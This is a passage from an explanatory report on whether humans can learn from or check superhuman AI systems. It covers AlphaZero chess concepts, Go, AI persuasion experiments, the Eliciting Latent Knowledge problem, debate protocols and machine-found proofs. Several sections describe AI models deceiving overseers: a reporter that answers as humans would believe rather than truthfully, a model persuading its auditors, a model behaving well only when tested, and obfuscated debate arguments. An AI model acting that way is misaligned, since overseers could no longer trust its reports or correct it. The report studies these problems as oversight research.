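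Some of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas, and some applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated a concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Positions that shared a concept improved the student's play more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. Filtering for teachability in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

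A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of patterns from grandmasters' games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. But the novelty filter is based on how grandmasters play, so it could count an idea as new even if they know it well and avoid it as too risky.

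This study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn, because the researchers selected concepts for teachability before any grandmaster saw them. The rejected candidates included ideas people already had, so the 97.6% is not an estimate of that share. The researchers also tested teachability on another version of AlphaZero, which might quickly learn something that no person could, or fail to learn something that a coach could explain in a sentence.

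All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
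| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain overwhelmingly unlikely to be luck. But if the 13 concepts are treated as independent results, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still more than twice 0.32, so it probably isn't luck, but this is less certain than the published figure suggests.

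A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters, although they did compare their student program with one that had studied random AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may only have learned that the puzzles called for strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway.

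In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further, so that Black will chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

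People can follow every step of this plan, so they can understand the reasons for the decision. The concept is harder to define. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what its puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned to find such moves without learning anything that he or she could put into words. Their conclusions also became more cautious. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), called AlphaZero's extra knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but the published paper presents the results only as a proof of concept.

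### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players. Two opponents take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. Schut and colleagues treat move 37 as a leading example of knowledge that only a machine had. But people may still be able to understand a move once they have seen it, even if they were unlikely to play it.

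Ke Jie, then the world's top player, was more pessimistic after losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated him.

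Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on similar methods appeared (summarised in Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*). Quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

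Other changes around 2017 might have caused the improvement, so the most useful evidence comes from players who could not use the programs. Bilalić and colleagues report a comparison between Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs, and players who had access. Only those with access improved significantly, though the players in the army may also have had less time to practise.

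Players also tried more new moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that the novelty and quality of players' moves rose together after superhuman programs arrived. Players could produce new moves without understanding them, just by memorising a program's play. But memorised moves would stop helping as soon as the opponent did something unexpected, so a lasting gain over whole games suggests that players did more than memorise.

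The change looks smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed the openings of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. Programs that had taught themselves the game used openings much like those people had developed over centuries. Beheim thinks AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary in 1916 but was not necessarily so in 2016.

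This makes Ke Jie's remark look too strong, at least for openings. It also somewhat supports the idea that different minds settle on the same concepts. But Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves of each game, and a program could play these as people do and still use unfamiliar ideas a hundred moves later.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines later stages of the game. It treats each position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas, and uses a Go program to estimate how strongly a change in one would affect the others. The paper calls the overall strength of these links tension. When tension is high, a player cannot settle one fight without affecting several more. Since 2016, professionals have sustained more tension than their predecessors, at levels close to the program Leela Zero's.

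Tension began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole explanation. High tension also doesn't show that somebody plays well, because random moves produce even more of it for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people's errors in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middle of the game, while the errors of the programs they studied stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

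### Chess players already had strong teachers

In chess, neural networks have brought no comparable improvement. Bilalić and colleagues compared over 11.6 million moves that elite players made between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of the Stockfish engine. The top 20 players improved gradually, and the top juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when home computers, strong chess programs and the internet became widely available. Bilalić and colleagues found no significant jump after AlphaZero and similar programs appeared in the late 2010s.

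Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated chess player, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. He went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020 and became more willing to sacrifice pieces for long-term advantages. Yet by Stockfish's standard, his moves in those years were no better than those at his peak in 2012 and 2013. He may have learned new ideas that were about as good as his old ones, or that gave opponents trouble without being objectively stronger.

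The difference between the two games probably arises because chess players had superhuman programs to learn from much earlier. Chess engines had overtaken the best humans by the mid-2000s, so top players had been learning from them for over a decade when AlphaZero appeared. Go players had no superhuman program until 2016. If this explanation is right, people learn a good deal when superhuman programs first appear, but little more as the programs improve.

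### A strategy that outlasted its machine teachers

Tournament records don't show how an idea passes from a machine to one person and then to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied this with 1,155 participants in an online game. Each player made ten moves through a network of points, and each move won or lost something. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten moves worth 200 each. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach moves worth 400 and earn up to

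7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

Players saw only the moves immediately available, so they had to accept the losses before seeing what followed. A machine learner discovered the strategy after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

Brinkmann and colleagues divided the players into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In 15 groups, three machines played in the first generation only, while the other 15 groups were entirely human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of some earlier players, chose one to learn from and watched that player's moves. They did not know whether they had chosen a machine.

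Among the 600 people in the human-only groups, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that discovery. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, the strategy survived to the last generation, long after the machines had gone. The other six groups learned it and then lost it. Because every network was new, players could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Many players in the mixed groups understood the strategy as well as copying it, since about 30% to 50% in each later generation wrote down that players should accept early losses, even though nobody had explained this to them.

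Brinkmann and colleagues give three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people: it must be hard enough that people seldom find it themselves, people must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be easy to recognise. In pilot tests, people found the simplest strategies without help but could not learn those that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers designed the final game to fall between these extremes, so, as with the filter for teachability, the result shows that people can learn some machine discoveries but not how common the learnable ones are.

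Small differences in the conditions may also matter. In the 2022 experiment, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues placed an algorithm second in a chain of eight players, each of whom saw only the previous player's attempt. The algorithm helped the next person, but later players soon lost the benefit because they copied moves with large initial losses less faithfully. Players could not choose whom to learn from, and the researchers had set the algorithm to play about as well as a person, which made its advantage harder to recognise.

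Brinkmann and colleagues say that AlphaGo gave people new intuitions about Go, but that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, has not yet done the same for protein folding, although it solves these problems at a superhuman level. They classify AlphaFold's discoveries as unlearnable. This seems premature, since "not yet" leaves open that somebody will extract a rule biologists can learn, and their experiment did not test whether anyone could. But the example does show that people can use a machine's results for years without gaining new intuitions from them.

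### What carries over from games

In a game, everyone agrees on the rules and can see who won, which makes a better strategy easy to recognise. Better choices are harder to recognise in many of the decisions people might want from a superhuman AI. If a system recommends an economic policy whose benefits take 20 years to appear, people will have trouble telling whether its reasoning was better than their own. Brinkmann and colleagues found in computer simulations that when rewards were very noisy, good strategies neither spread nor lasted. Outside games, people might therefore fail to adopt a machine's idea even if they could understand it.

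Players who learn from machines also go on losing to them. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which the difference *D* between two players' ratings predicts how many points per game the weaker one will score, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Carlsen is rated about 700 points below Stockfish, so he should score a little under 2% of the available points against it. In Go, Beheim puts the best human rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185, so the human should score about one point in 1,600 games. These figures are rough because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

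We can't tell from the size of the rating gap how much the winner knows that the loser could never learn. Stockfish examines far more positions than any person can, so a player who understood every idea behind its moves would still lose by calculating too little. But the engine might also win partly through ideas that people cannot learn, and the ratings would look the same. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give people much more time than a tournament allows. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters study without a time limit and try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why those moves fail. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning from superhuman models may also speed up now that some of them can explain their reasoning in English, although this will help only if the explanations match the real reasons.

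Competition can discourage AI developers from stopping to study their models, but it encourages chess grandmasters to study engines, because a year of study gives them an advantage over their rivals. Chess players have had strong incentives and two decades with superhuman engines. They have learned a great deal from the engines but have not come close to matching them.

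## Whether people can check an explanation from a more capable system

Explanations of chess moves are unusually easy to test, because a player who doubts an engine's advice can try another move against the engine and see what happens. Suppose instead that a medical AI recommends a drug and explains that the drug will reduce inflammation in the small blood vessels. The doctor understands the explanation well enough to repeat it to the patient. But if the AI had recommended a different drug, it could have given an equally clear explanation, and the doctor would have been just as satisfied.

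Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives the value of a satisfying explanation as evidence:

odds that it is true, afterwards = odds beforehand × P(satisfying | true) / P(satisfying | false)

If true and false explanations both satisfy the doctor 90% of the time, the fraction is 1, and a satisfying explanation should not change the doctor's confidence. If false ones satisfy the doctor only 9% of the time, a satisfying explanation moves the odds that it is true from even to ten to one. An explanation that nobody can test is close to the first case. Even if it is true, the doctor has not really learned the reasons for the decision, because a false explanation would have seemed just as good.

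Mathematics is a partial exception, since a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A chain of thought doesn't offer the same assurance, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Convincing people without informing them

Experiments on persuasion suggest that the fraction is often close to 1. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a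 chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people gave an average of almost 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity when the persuader was AI rather than a professional fundraiser.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let debaters practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place.

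People were very bad at noticing when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People's feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A developer who rewards a system for explanations that people find informative might therefore get more claims instead of truer ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a system with aims of its own could use persuasion on its auditors.

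These were short chats with online volunteers who had little reason to check anything, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An engineer auditing a model would have more knowledge and much more time. Checking 37 claims at ten minutes each takes about six hours, which is too long for a 14-minute chat but easy for a laboratory without rivals. So without competitive pressure, this obstacle would mostly disappear if people could check each claim independently. Extra time helps much less with claims about things that only the AI system can detect.

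### A reporter that answers as people would

Developers could try to train the system to tell the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why this is difficult even for very simple questions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical vault in which an AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a series of actions. If a burglar is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor can forecast the picture correctly only if its activations somehow represent the tampering. To extract this information, the owners add a reporter, which reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

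The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. One, a direct translator, converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Owners' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
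|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A burglar takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A burglar tapes a photograph over the lens | Photograph with a visible edge | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A burglar leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | In the room (wrong) | Gone | In the room |

If the owners train only on cases like the first three, both reporters get the same score, so training does not favour the honest one. They differ only in the last case, where the owners most need help. Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not show which kind it is. In an imagined dialogue in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a system that gives whatever answer people are most likely to believe says it is honest.

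Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training then favours the wrong reporter. Suppose the owners label 1,000 cases and get five wrong because of hidden tampering. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995.

Christiano and colleagues considered many remedies and looked for a situation in which each would fail. For example, the owners could penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs. But if the predictor represents the world in a complicated enough way, translating it could be more complicated than simulating a human. AI assistants could also teach the owners enough science to label harder cases, but this might take far more computing than training the predictor did.

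That last objection depends heavily on competition. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that costs only slightly more than training an unrestricted system, so that nobody would have an economic reason to skip it. A single world laboratory could afford to spend a hundred times as much. Even a human simulator would give true answers if people eventually learned everything relevant that the predictor had learned, because it would be simulating people with true beliefs. Christiano and colleagues also speculate that people might recognise the right translation within a few years by examining a finished predictor, even if discovering the same things themselves would have taken tens of thousands of years.

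But if the predictor relies on concepts that people can never learn, there may always be cases that people cannot label, and the two reporters could still disagree about those. How much of the problem would remain without competitive pressure therefore depends largely on whether people can learn the system's concepts.

The report also sets a deliberately strict standard, rejecting a method if it fails in any plausible situation. Its counterexamples therefore show that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not how often training would go wrong in practice. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a method meeting this standard exists.

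### Letting a second system look for the mistake

A person who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once somebody points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, whose verdict determines their reward.

Suppose one system, the proposer, claims to know the result of a calculation with a billion steps. At ten seconds a step, a person would need 1,390 working years to check it. In a debate, the proposer states what the calculation had produced by the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the other system, the critic, picks the half it disputes. The proposer then gives the halfway result for that part, and they continue. The disputed part halves each time, so after

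log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30

rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check in ten seconds.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge whose working time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as its square or cube, for instance) can use debate to settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think such a judge could settle far fewer questions alone. However, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always gets the last small question right.

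A judge who has looked at one step in a billion has verified the result without understanding it. Debate could still help people understand the result, because the systems could argue about whether a short summary of the reasons is accurate. If debate worked well enough, people could read the summary instead of doing most of the 1,390 person-years of checking.

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. To identify a false claim, the critic would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers this large. The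 critic therefore has to guess, and will almost certainly dispute a true claim within a few rounds.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In earlier experiments where people debated physics questions, the dishonest side could often build a long argument whose error an equally expert opponent could not find.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

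*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that a flaw nobody can find counts against the proposer. The critic only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than having to find the false part. The proposer must then pick a part and state whether the estimate is too high or too low, and its reward grows with the error in the estimate. If one of ten claims is false and neither system can tell which, the critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. The proposer will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

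Honest proposers pay for this protection, because they can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

P(conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* · *ε*

where a larger *ρ* means a more delicate argument. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

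The method quickly becomes impractical for delicate arguments. The theorem guarantees an honest proposer an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate divides the claim. For the drug studies with three divisions, this is 1/256. In the billion-step calculation, both halves must be right at every division, so *ρ* is 2 and *d* is 30. The guaranteed reward is then about one two-billionth of a point, which is too small to be useful for training. The method therefore seems better suited to conclusions with many independent pieces of evidence than to long chains of reasoning.

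The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument along with false ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. A July 2026 revision of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. Experts can evidently miss a flaw even in a fairly short proof by people trying to be clear.

There is less evidence about how debate works in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in earlier experiments, but most of these used language models as both debaters and judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that biases undermine the method. Each of its debate turns has fixed evidence and a fixed conclusion, and separate instructions set the style, so researchers can change the wording without changing the facts. If a judge's verdict depends on style alone,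 the better-supported side may lose.

A laboratory without rivals could train its judges more carefully, hold longer debates and insist on complete written arguments. It could also refuse to act on claims that had no stable argument, though it would give up some of the system's abilities. But it still could not factor the 600-digit number in a reasonable time. Ending competition would not help when the problem is so hard that neither system can find the flaw.

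### Predicting new cases

Researchers can also test the person who received the explanation. Someone who understands a concept that a system uses should be able to predict how the system will apply it to new cases. The experiment with AlphaZero's chess concepts used a similar test, in which grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles they had not seen.

Researchers can test an explanation without knowing the right answer to the underlying problem. Suppose a medical system uses a pattern in blood tests to sort patients into two groups of equal size. Researchers explain the pattern to a doctor, who then predicts how the system will sort 20 new patients. Someone who guessed would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. A doctor who does this well has almost certainly learned something about the system, even if nobody yet knows why the two groups matter.

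Researchers need to choose cases where the explanation and simpler guesses lead to different predictions, such as two patients who look alike to a doctor but whom the system would put in different groups. Otherwise, if the system puts 90% of patients in one group, a doctor who always names that group will average 18 out of 20 without understanding the explanation.

Catching rare exceptions takes much more work. If a system departs from its explanation in one case in a million, a thousand random cases have only a 0.1% chance of including an exception. For a 95% chance, researchers need about three million cases. At ten seconds each, checking them would take a little over four person-years for a single concept, or more than 4,000 for a system with a thousand important concepts. A patient laboratory could do this more easily than a company that replaces its model every few months. But extra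 time would not help if the system could recognise tests and followed its stated explanation only during them.

Being able to predict a system's answers also doesn't show that the answers are true. The vault's owners could learn to predict everything the human simulator tells them and still not know that the diamond was gone.

### A model that teaches its user

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's concepts from examples, because AlphaZero could not discuss them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model's ability to hold a conversation. In agentic interpretability, the model estimates what a person knows and misunderstands, and offers help based on that without waiting for the right question. Over many exchanges, the person should get better at anticipating the model.

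The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone. In a hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It introduces a concept the player lacks, sets puzzles to illustrate it and answers questions. This might work considerably better than showing the player solutions without comment.

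Kim and colleagues expect the method to be hard to evaluate because the learner's replies are part of it. Two people will have different conversations with the same model, so researchers will have trouble repeating an experiment or changing one thing at a time. Other language models could partly stand in for human learners, but a model might learn from an explanation that no person could follow.

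The method also depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be unsuitable if a model successfully deceives people, and that inspecting the network directly may be better when safety is at stake. Good teaching and manipulation both require knowing what a person will find convincing, and the human simulator in the vault example relies on this knowledge. Making a model better at teaching could therefore also make it better at misleading people.

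Researchers might reduce this risk by questioning a model while they strengthen or suppress parts of its network. Kim and colleagues compare this to surgeons talking to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the changes the researchers observed. That would make deception harder, but only to the extent that the researchers could interpret those changes.

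Kim and colleagues want this work done while models are still largely cooperative and most of their knowledge is not superhuman. Competition shortens that period by bringing stronger models sooner. A laboratory without rivals could stay at this stage for decades, learning from its model and testing students on cases the model had not chosen. If it later built a far more capable system, what the students had learned would help only as far as the new system used the same concepts, and they would have to test its explanations all over again.

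## Machine-found proofs and what mathematicians understand of them

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so mathematicians can establish that the proof is correct without understanding it. If the code states the intended theorem, a proof that passes is almost certainly correct. But the check doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

A mathematician who understands a proof can usually pick out the idea that makes it work, shorten the argument or apply the idea to another problem. Some proofs have been certified, meaning that software has checked them, but have remained poorly understood in this sense for decades.

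### Fifty years with the four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour a map of England's counties so that neighbours always differed. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four are enough for every flat map, but they relied on a computer to check a large number of cases. In the 50 years since, with no commercial race, mathematicians have not found a proof that a person can follow in full.

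The plan of the proof is fairly easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out.

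In a map of *F* countries whose borders meet three at a time, the average number of neighbours is

6 − 12/*F*

The average number of neighbours per country on a map is always below six, so some country has five or fewer. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that he had dealt with all these cases, but 11 years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced the single country with a long list of larger arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. They also showed that every arrangement on the list is reducible, which means it cannot appear in such a map, so no such map exists.

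Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) report in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that they tried to read this proof and soon gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had independently checked even the part meant to be checked by hand in full. They spent a year making a simpler proof of the same kind. They estimate that a person could check in a few months that its list of arrangements is complete, but only a computer can check that those arrangements are reducible.

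Published counts for the 1976 list disagree, probably because Appel and Haken trimmed it over the years. Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* gives 1,834 arrangements, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,482, and Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gives 1,476. The counts for later lists are not in dispute.

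| Proof | Arrangements on the list |
|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,476 to 1,834 |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 |
| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | more than 8,200 |

The length of the list is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. Steinberger's list is longer because he allowed only the simplest kind of reducibility. Even the shortest list, with 633 arrangements, requires an enormous amount of checking. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, puts the number of cases at about 20 million for an arrangement surrounded by a ring of 14 countries, and 137 of the 633 are that size. At ten seconds a case, one person would need about 3,800 working years to check those 137 alone. A team of 3,800 people could finish in a year, but none of them would know any more about why four colours are enough.

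Gonthier finished formally verifying the whole theorem in 2005, using Coq, a system similar to Lean. He had first proved that part of the 1997 program met its specification, but the specification might have been wrong, and he could rule that out only by formalising everything. The work also produced some new mathematics, because he had to make every logical step explicit and look for simplifications to cope with the detail. He concluded that formalising a proof forces people to understand why it works. However, the new ideas concerned the framework of the proof, and the computer still had to check the millions of cases.

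Earlier proofs guaranteed only one reducible arrangement, or one short ring of countries that serves the same purpose. The proof by Inoue and colleagues guarantees a number of these that grows in proportion to the size of the map, which makes it possible to colour large maps much faster. People therefore know more about the theorem than they did in 1976. But the programs had to cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible surroundings, and Inoue and colleagues note that every correct proof so far relies on computers for cases that people could not reliably check.

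Perhaps no such proof exists. Interia GeekWeek's *Algorytm rozwiązał słynną zagadkę po 174 latach. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* (2026) quotes Mikkel Thorup, one of Inoue's co-authors, as calling it a "disease" to believe that such a simple statement must have a simple proof. He guesses that at least a thousand mathematicians have believed this and spent months on the problem. A thousand mathematicians averaging six months each would have spent 500 person-years. Their failure is some evidence against a short proof, but a laboratory with centuries to spare could put in much more work.

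### Proofs too long to read

A far longer computer proof concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that any colouring of the whole numbers in red and blue leaves some triple all one colour. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured to avoid this, and anyone with a computer can quickly check an example. The proof that no such colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 takes up about 200 terabytes.

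There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so the program had to rule out huge groups of them at once. Reading the proof nonstop at one character per second would take over six million years. People understand the method completely, and software has checked the result, but the proof gives no general reason why the limit falls at 7,825.

Without AI or commercial rivalry, people have also written proofs that hardly anyone can follow. Frederick Almgren spent more than a decade on a 1,728-page proof about the smoothness of surfaces like soap films in higher dimensions, which did not appear in print until 2000. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, is even longer and is the work of many mathematicians. A comment on Wadler's *Two articles on formal computer proof* (2005) quotes the mathematician E. B. Davies, who thought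 that any sufficiently able mathematician in 1875 could absorb the proof of any theorem within a few weeks, but that this was no longer close to true by 1975.

The classification still counts as understood by this report's standard if specialists between them understand all its parts, but they need to keep training successors. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* summarises an essay by the number theorist Frank Calegari, who recalls that mathematicians announced the classification in the 1980s and finished it about two decades later. Interest in the field then declined, though many good questions remained. Mathematicians had plenty of time to continue, but many chose to work on something else.

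### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

Many of the results are still uncertified. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, leaving 719. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that 300 main results, or about 42%, had been formalized in Lean. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that even these formal statements matched the original problems.

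The proof that software checks may also differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who studied only the paper could therefore spend months learning an argument that no software had checked.

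Readers have found the October manuscripts hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Calegari thinks that some of the ideas are outstanding, but that the papers are badly written and some of them are wrong.

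Bad writing can make a proof hard to understand, but somebody can rewrite it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, quotes Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society. She says that the AI proofs she has examined "bury the ideas themselves" because companies train models to find answers, not to help people understand them. A company without rivals might well train its models the same way, since software can reward correct proofs automatically, while a mathematician still has to judge whether a proof is clear.

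People can understand at least some of the ideas in machine-found proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises his own method in two of the solutions. The method replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He was stunned to see it applied to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart". So the model had found surprising uses for a human idea, rather than relying on a concept that people cannot form. But this was an early reaction to two results, and a mathematician is more likely to notice a familiar method than an unfamiliar one.

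### When people explain a machine's proof

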